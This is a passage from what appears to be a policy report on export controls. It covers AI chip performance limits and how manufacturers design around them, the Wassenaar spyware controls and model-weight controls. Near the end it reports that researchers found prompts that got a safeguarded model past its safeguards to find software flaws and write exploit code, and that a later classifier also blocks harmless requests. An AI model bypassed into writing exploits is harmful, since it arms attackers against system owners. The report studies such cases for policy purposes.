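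Because marketing is part of the test, the manufacturer has some control over its chip's legal status, but no marketing will exempt a chip at 4,800 or above. Combining the design test with this ceiling is stronger than using either alone. Without the ceiling, a company could sell an H100 as a gaming chip. If the ceiling were the only test, it would have to be either too high to cover small data-centre chips or low enough to cover many home computers.

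### What a foundry must presume

A foundry that makes chips to a customer's design has a harder problem, because it can see the pattern it prints but may not know how the customer will package the chip, how fast the chip will run or who will buy it. TSMC was in this position when it made the processor that analysts later found in a Huawei product.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to suspect that they needed a licence if a customer with a Chinese parent company ordered a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof by publishing the foundry due diligence rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Under the rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that an advanced logic chip is over the limit and meant for data centres.

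The Federal Register (2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption. They rely on BIS-approved designers, designers that meet set criteria, or approved packaging companies. A packaging company can confirm, for example, that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). Transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP, but an independent company can estimate it without trusting the designer's account of the chip's speed. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS narrowed these options in November 2026 for some designers it had not approved or authorised, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

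The drawback is that honest designers of large chips for phones, cars and networks have to prove that they are not making AI processors. This seems bearable while there are only a few advanced foundries and packaging companies to deal with.

### Reversals on sales to China, 2025–2026

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit, she would control it the next day. The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, sixteen months after that warning, and told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them, according to Becher (2025) in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, though the chip had not changed before either decision.

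On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200, and AMD its MI325X, for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials now decide case by case whether to license chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second for export from the United States to users in China. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so this limit too seems to have been set to fit a particular product. The H200 has a TPP of 15,800, compared with 2,368 for the chip whose sales the government had halted nine months before the rule took effect.

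BIS did not raise the 4,800 limit itself. Exporters still need a licence above it, but they have a better chance of getting one if they can certify several things:

- The product was already on sale in the United States.
- Shipments to China will not exceed half of those to American customers.
- American orders will not suffer delays.
- The buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory has tested samples.

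The laboratory test improves on the 2022 and 2023 rules, which used the highest speed in the manufacturer's brochure. But the case-by-case policy is less predictable than a fixed limit because its outcome depends on the officials who apply it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

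House committee records show that BIS approved licences to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, with the entries marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By then China's government was also restricting the trade. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August under Chinese import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

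This was still the policy in early December 2026. BIS presumes denial of licences for faster chips, such as Nvidia's B200 with a TPP of about 36,000, and for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, a rule of 19 November restored licence requirements for many other countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies there. The pending AI Overwatch Act would replace the presumption of denial for Blackwell-class chips, including the B200, with a temporary ban.

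### Ordinary products overtake the limit

Governments limited computer exports by performance before they did so for AI chips. In July 1989 the US Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for a common class of personal computer sold to the Soviet bloc, after finding "foreign availability", meaning that suppliers not subject to the control were selling comparable machines.

In the 1990s the United States measured computer performance in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996 it set the export limit for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia at 7,000. It raised this to 12,300 in 1999, 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every fifteen months. Military buyers faced a stricter limit of 2,000, which Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop exceeded in 1999, a fact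 Apple used in a television advertisement.

In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, a new measure set out in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The limit began at 0.75 weighted teraflops and had reached 70 by 2023. This measure has become outdated in a different way from MTOPS, because it counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which scientists use for simulations, while AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer. An H200 performs at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which the formula reduces to about 60 weighted teraflops, so a computer with one H200 falls under the limit. An H20 performs only 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second.

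The 4,800 limit is also becoming outdated. The RTX 4090 exceeded it when BIS adopted the 2023 rule, and Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China. The RTX 4090's successor, the RTX 5090 of 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700. The data-centre test has delayed the problem by exempting slower consumer chips, but BIS will have to either keep raising the limit or regulate gaming computers.

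### Buyers join many weaker chips

A performance limit on each chip does not limit the total computing power a buyer can assemble. In December 2000 the US General Accounting Office judged the controls on high-performance computers ineffective, in part because buyers could link machines that were each below the limit.

Limits on performance density make it harder to avoid the controls by splitting a chip into smaller ones, but they don't prevent it. If a manufacturer split an H100 into ten equal pieces, each would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1,580, below the 1,600 at which the density limits begin. Together, the ten would have the same TPP as the original, but they would need more packaging, cabling and electricity.

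As a rough estimate, matching the computing speed of 10,000 H100s would take about 67,000 H20s, assuming the H20s lost no more time than the H100s in sharing work between chips. Wccftech reports a price of $12,000 per H20, so they would cost about $800 million, compared with $250 million for the H100s at $25,000 each. The H20s would also draw nearly four times as much power. A well-funded developer could afford this, unlike a small group.

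Manufacturers outside the control can also make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. In 2025 Huawei introduced the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its own processors. By industry estimates, it outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip system of the same period but uses about four times the power. The US limits do not apply to Huawei's domestic sales, so they can only keep better chips out of the Chinese market.

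The direct remedy is to add up the chips' performance. BIS did this in its remote-access rule of November 2026, which applies above 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s. Officials then need to know who holds or uses each chip, whereas they can classify a product from its data sheet alone.

### Better methods need less compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used data on models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Amodei, an industry insider who was arguing for chip controls at the time, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

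If the computing power needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, it fell about 76-fold between October 2022 and December 2026. The range given by Ho and colleagues implies a fall of between 12-fold and 1,000-fold. On the central estimate, about 130 H100s can now do what took 10,000 in October 2022. To keep the same capability out of reach, BIS would have had to cut its performance limit from 4,800 to about 63, well below the roughly 280 scored by the AI processor in a 2023 iPhone.

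In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues could attribute less than 100-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency to methods that help at any scale. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, and progress for small models was much slower than earlier estimates implied. Groups with few chips may therefore benefit less than the overall estimate suggests.

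The limit may need to rise as consumer products get faster, or fall as better methods let developers do more with less computing power. Which matters more depends on what the limit is for. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, BIS can raise the limit as the leading chips improve, because both sides get better methods. If the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability from everyone outside a trusted group, as Hendrycks and his co-authors want to do with rogue actors, the limit has to fall as methods improve, and within a few years it will cover ordinary electronics. BIS's former limit of 10²⁶ operations for model weights has the same problem.

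### Repairs that fit a chip, and repairs that do not

A drug maker can turn a designer precursor into the same drug as before, but a buyer of H20s gets slower chips. A chip limit can therefore achieve part of its purpose even when manufacturers design around it, provided it measures the performance that matters. The 2022 limit on link speed largely did not, while the 2023 limits did for training but not for running models.

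The measure is therefore worth correcting, as BIS did with density in 2023 and memory bandwidth in 2026. BIS can also act faster than an international body. Its first correction took a year, whereas CSIS estimates that adding an item to the Wassenaar lists can take up to three.

Officials can announce some corrections to a threshold in advance. The foundry rule, as first published, raised the permitted transistor count for chips without high-bandwidth memory to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Scheduling an increase gives buyers no reason to stockpile, but scheduling a cut would. BIS defended the sudden start of its 2022 controls by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese companies stockpile.

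AI chips have too large a lawful market for regulators to list a whole family of them, as the drug Commission did with the glycidic esters. It would also be hard to punish a company for designing a chip to fall below a limit, because that looks much the same as complying with the limit. The January 2026 conditions address such designs more narrowly, by requiring that China receive at most half as many of a chip as American customers do. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so Nvidia can no longer get case-by-case review for one. It has to offer a new chip that Americans also buy, and that chip is likely to be faster.

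## Definition by function: the Wassenaar intrusion-software controls

When the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decided to control spyware in 2013, they defined it by what it does, because it has no equivalent of a chip's processing speed for officials to limit. The definition covered commercial spyware but also many of the tools that engineers use to protect computers, and the members took four years to fix it.

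### What the 2013 entry covered

The British and French governments proposed the additions with Europe's spyware industry in mind. Its companies were selling governments packages that let an operator break into a phone or laptop, copy its messages and passwords, and turn on its microphone. Anderson (2015), in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, a joint submission with Human Rights Watch and four other organisations, cited leaked documents from the Italian company Hacking Team, whose customers included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan.

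The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) reproduces the definition of intrusion software, which has two conditions. The first is that the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the machine.

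The second condition concerns function, and the software has to do only one of two things to meet it:

- extract data from a computer or other networked device, or modify data on it
- modify the "standard execution path" of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside

Spyware is made to extract data. The clause about execution paths describes the first step in many break-ins, where an attacker uses a flaw in a program to make it run the attacker's commands. The definition excludes a few kinds of product by name, including debuggers, copy-protection software, and software that owners install to track their devices.

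The members controlled the systems, equipment and software that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology (technical information) for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. In a typical spyware sale, the server that infects the victim's phone and the console the operator uses therefore both need a licence, but the program installed on the phone does not.

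This two-step form made sense because antivirus researchers constantly send one another samples of malicious code, often across borders, and requiring a licence for each sample would have slowed them more than it slowed the spyware companies. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they meant to curb trade in the systems that deliver intrusion software, not to control the exploits and malware that researchers handle. But the entry on technology worked against this aim, because a researcher who could send an exploit abroad without a licence might still need one to explain how to write it.

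### Four ordinary cases

Security engineers soon tested the wording on their own work. The table applies the 2013 text to four common activities.

| Activity | Covered in 2013? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a penetration-testing tool, which testers use to break into a client's network with its permission | Yes, in many cases | The tool delivers and controls intrusion software, as an attacker's tool does |
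| Reporting a bug to a foreign software vendor | Partly | The flaw and the exploit code are uncontrolled, but an explanation of how to develop the exploit could count as controlled technology |
| Giving a conference talk | No, if the talk is open to the public | Wassenaar exempts published information, though not details that the speaker shares only in private |
| Running an automatic updater | Arguably, if it has to get past a protective measure | It makes a program run instructions from outside |

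Penetration-testing tools are the clearest case of legitimate software that meets the definition, and BIS confirmed in 2015 that the entries included them. A tester who wants to know whether a bank's defences would stop a criminal has to do what the criminal would do, so a tool that did not meet the definition would test those defences poorly. The difference is that the bank has agreed to the tester's attack, which cannot be determined from the software itself.

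Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, gave examples from defensive software. Microsoft's Detours library, which engineers use to fix and monitor software, intercepts running programs and changes what they do. BlackICE, an early personal firewall, installed itself by modifying the standard execution path of Windows. Bratus and colleagues compared such techniques to a carpenter's saws and hammers. They somewhat overstated the problem, because software must also meet the condition about evading defences, and much ordinary software doesn't.

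Bratus (2015) replied in a later note, *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, that this condition narrows the definition very little. Defenders also routinely have to bypass protective measures, for example when ransomware uses them to hinder the recovery of a computer. His main objection was to the word "standard", because a program has no standard execution path apart from the one its programmers intended, and nobody can reliably work out their intentions from the code. If engineers could, they would find security flaws easily and there would be much less need for export controls on spyware. The definition was drafted to avoid judging the exporter's intent, but it still depends on the intent of whoever wrote the program under attack.

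Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) reviewed the dispute over the Wassenaar intrusion-software controls and found many ambiguities in attempts to define cyber weapons rigorously. The chemical lists avoid this problem because a laboratory test can identify a sample.

Bratus and his colleagues proposed defining "exfiltration software" instead, meaning roughly software that sends data out of a computer without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. This definition better captures what was wrong with Hacking Team's product, and it would exclude most penetration testing because the client has agreed to it. It would miss software that only sabotages a machine, but the human rights case for the controls was about surveillance. Whether software meets the definition also depends on what people have agreed to, which an official cannot determine by examining the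 software.

### The American proposal and the repair

EU countries put the 2013 text into law with little public argument. In the United States, BIS published a proposal on 20 May 2015 and asked for comments. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, and officials would by default have refused licences for products that contained or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. Applicants might also have had to hand over source code. BIS expected to soften these terms by issuing broad licences to some kinds of customer.

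Google's Martin and Willis (2015) wrote that the company would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. Its engineers work in many countries, and the rule could have applied to their emails, bug-tracking systems and even some conversations in person. Google also paid outside researchers in more than 30 countries to report flaws. A large company could afford the lawyers, but The Register (2015) reported that an individual researcher would struggle with the cost. It also reported that applicants had to be legal adults, which was a problem in a field with many talented teenagers.

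Some of the trouble came from the American draft rather than from Wassenaar. The draft left out an exemption for mass-market software that the Wassenaar text allowed. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Britain's version did not affect vulnerability reporting, while the American one could be read to cover it. Anderson and the other human rights advocates still wanted a control, but a narrower one. They suggested restricting technology for developing intrusion software only when it went to government users or was for military or police purposes. This would have fitted the spyware trade well, since its products were expensive, depended on ongoing support from the seller, and went mainly to governments.

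The European experience suggests that better national drafting would not have been enough. RCE Security, a researcher's blog, described a student who could not publish his dissertation in full because the definitions were unclear. In September 2015 HP withdrew from a Tokyo contest that awards researchers prizes for revealing phone flaws to manufacturers, because Japan's version of the controls was difficult to comply with. No official had refused a licence in either case. Both held back because they could not tell what the law covered, so licensing statistics would not include them.

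BIS received almost 300 comments and gave up the proposal. It could not solve the problem alone, because the American government had committed itself to the Wassenaar text and needed a consensus of the other members to change it. The negotiations took two years. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists three significant changes, which the members published in December 2017:

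- They replaced "operation" and "communication with" by "command and control", to describe malicious tools more specifically.
- They exempted technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
- They exempted products that only provide basic software updates.

Only the first of these changes refines the description of a function. The members defined vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, for the purpose of fixing it. A researcher can therefore send a technical explanation to the vendor under the exemption, but may need a licence to send the same explanation to a broker who resells exploits. The note on updates requires authorisation from the system's owner or administrator. The members made their functional definition workable by adding conditions on purpose, recipient and consent.

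### The licence exception of 2021

BIS adopted the amended entries in October 2021, and they took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. It combined them with a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the controlled items to most destinations without applying. The main restrictions depend on the customer:

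- Embargoed countries cannot receive the items under the exception.
- Most government users in a longer list of countries that raise security concerns, including China and Russia, need a licence.
- Private users in some of those countries also need one, unless they are banks, insurers, medical institutions or subsidiaries of American companies, or need the items to fix a flaw or respond to an attack.
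- No exporter may use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's authorisation.

Under the last restriction, a company may sell the tool to a penetration tester who has the client's consent, but not to a buyer it has reason to think will attack other people's systems.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) show that the need for a licence can depend on who is present. An American security expert can train the staff of a private company in China to respond to attacks, but may need a licence to teach the same course if Chinese officials also attend. The guidance also confirms that exploit code is not controlled, that a researcher may privately report an exploit to a foreign vendor, and that public university courses on penetration testing are exempt. Much penetration-testing software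 stays under the older encryption controls because it encrypts data or cracks passwords.

DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) judged that the exception depended so heavily on the facts of each case that it would help only a narrow subset of exporters. BIS expected the rule's overall impact to be minimal. The law firm seems too pessimistic about a company that sells to private customers in Europe or Japan, because such a company has few conditions to check. Its warning is fairer for a company with government customers in the Gulf, but those were the sales the 2013 members wanted officials to examine.

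The guidance may also leave a gap. BIS treats a program that meets the definition of intrusion software as uncontrolled, even if it can also deliver or command other intrusion software. A spyware company would still need a licence for the separate console and servers its customers use, so the gap may matter little in practice. But sellers can affect a product's legal status by choosing which functions to put in which program, much as Nvidia could by adjusting a chip's speed.

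### What happened to the spyware sellers

The American delay had little direct effect on the companies behind the original scandal, which were based in Europe and Israel. Evidence from those places is patchy. Journalists who asked EU governments for licensing figures in 2017 counted at least 317 approvals for surveillance technology since 2014 and 14 refusals, a refusal rate of about 4 per cent. The figures cover several kinds of equipment, so they do not show how many approvals were for intrusion software. They also leave out companies that expected a refusal and never applied. Korzak argues that governments still need to collect and publish such data before anyone can assess the controls properly.

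Hacking Team's history gives some support to both defenders and critics of the listing. In late 2014, before the listing took effect in EU law, Italy used a catch-all control to stop the company's exports on human rights grounds, but soon relented. It then gave Hacking Team a global licence, a single permission for sales to many countries. In July 2015 an intruder published the company's internal emails, and in spring 2016 the Italian government revoked the licence, so the company had to apply separately for each sale outside the EU. The listing gave officials a licence they could revoke, but they did so only after the leak had shown the public who the customers were.

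The German case is stronger evidence for the control. The German government said it had granted no licences for intrusion software since 2015, yet researchers kept finding recent versions of FinSpy, made by the Munich company FinFisher, in use abroad. Campaigners filed a criminal complaint in 2019 about a suspected sale to Turkey. Police searched the company's offices in 2020, it was insolvent by early 2022, and in May 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with exporting without a licence. To convict them, prosecutors would have to prove an unlicensed sale but not their complicity in what Turkish officials did with the software, whereas the prosecutors in the van Anraat case had to connect a chemical trader to war crimes.

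Wassenaar did not cover NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, because Israel is not a member. Korzak notes that Israel generally follows the Wassenaar lists but adopted less stringent controls on intrusion software. NSO still needed Israeli export licences, which the government granted for customers that later used Pegasus against journalists and political opponents. EU membership did not guarantee stricter decisions. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had licensed the sale of another spyware product, Predator, to Madagascar. In these cases the item was on a list and an official had examined the sale, but the governments approved customers that human rights groups would have refused.

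### From listing products to penalising companies

In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its rule on intrusion software, BIS put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List. American suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to US export rules, and officials presume denial. The listing restricts what NSO can buy, whereas the Wassenaar control licenses what it sells. Officials therefore do not have to decide whether a particular program is intrusion software. The Treasury went further in March 2024 by imposing financial sanctions on people and companies linked to Intellexa, the group that sells Predator, although it lifted them for three individuals in December 2025.

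Britain and France, the governments behind the 2013 proposal, started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on how states and companies should behave in the market for hacking tools. In April 2025 a group of states endorsed a voluntary code of practice. The code covers governments as buyers and users as well as regulators, which an export list cannot do. But states that sign it can ignore it, and some major sellers and buyers have not signed.

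Critics can reasonably call the 2013 control a failure. Its text covered defensive work, one of the most important members took more than eight years to apply it, and the spyware market grew meanwhile. The European Parliament's committee of inquiry found in 2023 that several EU governments had used Pegasus in breach of EU law, and no export control would have prevented a government from spying on its own citizens.

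On a more favourable view, the listing gave governments a modest legal basis for later action. Korzak credits it with setting a precedent for considering human rights in Wassenaar decisions, and in 2021 the EU developed the idea by adding a catch-all control on unlisted surveillance products that might be used for internal repression. The FinFisher prosecution also depended on a licence requirement. The argument is weaker for the American measures, because the Entity List and Treasury sanctions rest on separate powers that did not require a Wassenaar entry. The control seems to have helped in a few European cases, after journalists or campaigners had already found the evidence.

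### The same dispute over AI models in 2026

Security researchers made similar objections in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to its Mythos and Fable models. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) reports a cybersecurity chief executive's statement that the research behind the order had been defensive. Seventy-six experts signed an open letter calling the restrictions dangerous because they took a tool for finding flaws away from defenders, according to AI Pulse's *US government limits export of powerful AI models to cybersecurity defenders* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The department later dropped the licence requirement for giving named organisations and foreign employees access to Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.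 As in 2017, the government exempted some defenders only after they had lost access or feared losing it.

A functional definition of a dangerous model would have the same problem with penetration testing. Officials could define it as a model that finds and exploits software flaws above a certain success rate, and unlike the Wassenaar drafters, they could measure this with a test. But a program's owner needs to find its flaws to fix them, and a high score would not show whether the model's user was a hospital's security team or a gang planning to extort the hospital.

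The Wassenaar experience suggests consulting practitioners before governments agree on a text. Microsoft objected to holding the debate behind closed doors. BIS consulted in 2015, and the comments kept a bad rule out of American law, but by then 41 governments had settled the wording. Secrecy is easier to justify when officials believe a model poses an immediate danger, because a long consultation would give people time to copy or use it. Even then, officials could ask a small group of security researchers to test a draft on ordinary cases, which would take days rather than years.

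Exempting defensive exchange from the start would also help. The closest AI equivalent of a bug report is a researcher's message telling a developer about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training. Under a broad control on technology for misusing models, a researcher in Berlin might need a licence to warn a company in California. The 2017 definition of vulnerability disclosure could be adapted with few changes, since it depends on whether the recipient is responsible for fixing the problem. An exemption limited to those recipients would not help researchers who want to publish their findings, so the law would need to protect publication as well.

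Where function cannot separate attack from defence, governments can regulate the seller's conduct. They could require an AI company that runs a model on its own servers to verify customers who want its strongest hacking abilities, keep records, watch for attacks on systems the customer does not own, and cut off anyone who carries them out. The company could do this more easily than a spyware company, which typically installs its product on the customer's premises. NSO also said that it vetted its customers and investigated misuse, and its history is a reason not to leave the checks to the seller. Regulators would need access to the records and the power to penalise a company that ignored them. This approach would not work for a model whose weights have been published, because the developer no longer controls it.

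## Model weights as a controlled item

A company that runs a model on its own servers can close a customer's account, but it cannot shut off a copy of the weights on somebody else's machines. This is the main reason for wanting weights on a control list. The United States had an entry for them from January 2025 to November 2026, though no exporter had to comply with it. When the Commerce Department restricted a model in June 2026, it used a letter to one company instead.

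### A file and a service

A drug maker uses up a precursor, and only one buyer can hold a given chip at a time. Model weights, however, can be copied without removing the original. Each copy costs almost nothing to make, works as well as the original, and can itself be copied. Sales records therefore show how many copies the developer has supplied, but not how many exist.

Anyone who obtains a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they would take up 5.6 terabytes, and just holding them in memory would require about 40 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Compressing each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality, would reduce this to about ten chips. Chip controls can make stolen weights harder to use, but they would have to be very tight to keep a determined group from getting ten chips.

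Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* distinguishes between holding a model's weights and using the model remotely. Someone with the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. Most users don't need the weights because they use the model over the internet. A government therefore has to decide whether to control the weights, access to the running model, or particular answers.

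### ECCN 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an entry for model weights on the US control list in its rule of 13 January 2025, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The entry's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) is 4E091. Officials were concerned that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance.

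The entry covered "closed" models, those with unpublished weights, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would need a licence for every destination. An exception covered companies based in 18 allied and partner countries if they stored the weights securely. BIS would review most other applications with a presumption of denial.

Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer knows roughly how large a run will be before it starts, and nobody has to test the finished model. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, for example, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 30,000 chips for a little over three months. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, BIS believed that no existing model met the entry's criteria. Developers would therefore have had time to prepare.

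The main objection is that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, since its data and later training also matter. The proxy also weakens over time. Ho and colleagues estimated that, for earlier models, the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months. If that continued, by November 2026 a model would have needed about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the limit, to do what took 10²⁶ when BIS wrote the rule.

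BIS could have based its controls on tests for dangerous abilities instead of on training compute. Tests would more directly measure what officials feared, but a developer would not know whether it needed a licence until it had finished the model, and the result would depend on how well the testers drew out the model's abilities. A sensible combination would test only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, then control those that showed dangerous abilities.

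### Three exemptions

BIS exempted published weights altogether. American export rules generally exclude published material, and courts have treated computer code as speech, so a ban on publication would have faced a constitutional challenge. BIS also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had noted in an earlier report that open weights let developers with fewer resources take part in AI research and let users run a model without sending their data to another company.

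Another exemption covered closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one. The reasoning was that a licence achieves little when the buyer can download something better. But BIS measured power only by the number of operations used in training. An inefficiently trained open model could therefore have exempted closed models that were better than it, while an efficiently trained one might have exempted none. Any developer in the world could also have raised the limit. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed American model trained with fewer would have become exempt.

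BIS also exempted closed models that companies built on published weights, as long as the additional training did not exceed 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. Without this exemption, a company that adapted a large published model to its own business might have needed a licence to send the result to a foreign office.

The exemption for published weights was the most awkward. Under the rule, an American developer needed a licence to sell a copy of its weights to a company in India, but not to publish them for everyone, India included. The controls applied only to models whose owners already had a commercial reason to guard them. In January 2025 this gap was hypothetical, because no known open-weight model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*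 (2025). BIS had good legal reasons for leaving the gap open, but the entry would have become less useful each time somebody published a stronger model.

The rule also covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology, so that developers could not avoid it by moving training overseas. This would have been hard to enforce against an uncooperative developer, because an investigator could not tell from the finished weights which chips had produced them and would have needed records from the data centre.

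### How the entry ended

Exporters did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced it would rescind and replace the rule, and BIS said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. Morrison Foerster attributes the earlier protests to the rule's impact on industry and allied governments. Most of the rule dealt with chips, and little of the public argument was about weights.

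The entry stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, to determine whether the May press release was itself a rule, according to Pillsbury. BIS sent a rule rescinding parts of the framework for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. It removed the entry on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips, and the American list has had no entry for model weights since. Nobody ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091, so its history is no evidence of whether such a control would work.

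### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

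On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The Commerce Department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, the Miami Herald reported. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

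The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. In its later tests, every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the comparison is the right one to make, because if models already on sale could do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker.

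On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, having decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie (2026). The letter exempted those organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. It did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) noted, so for four days some users had access to Mythos 5 while nobody could use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

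The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and that this classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

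### A letter compared with a list entry

Export lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. BIS informs a company that a particular transaction needs a licence, and the requirement applies at once. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

| | ECCN 4E091 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Any exporter of covered weights | Anthropic |
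| What it covered | Weights of closed models above 10²⁶ operations | Two named models, including remote access to them |
| Notice | Four months, with public comment | None |
| Criteria | Training operations, published in advance | No technical criteria |
| Foreign employees | Exempt if they were permanent staff of companies from approved countries | Anthropic's own were included, until 26 June for Mythos 5 and 30 June for Fable 5 |
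| How it ended | Formal repeal, eighteen months after BIS stopped short of enforcing it | The government lifted it after eighteen days |

A letter is better suited to an emergency, because if a model gave attackers a new weapon, four months' notice would let them use it or try to steal it. But other developers could not tell from this letter what would lead to a similar order for them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he told Congress the order was a step towards objective standards for reviewing advanced models. Setting those standards first would have been fairer.

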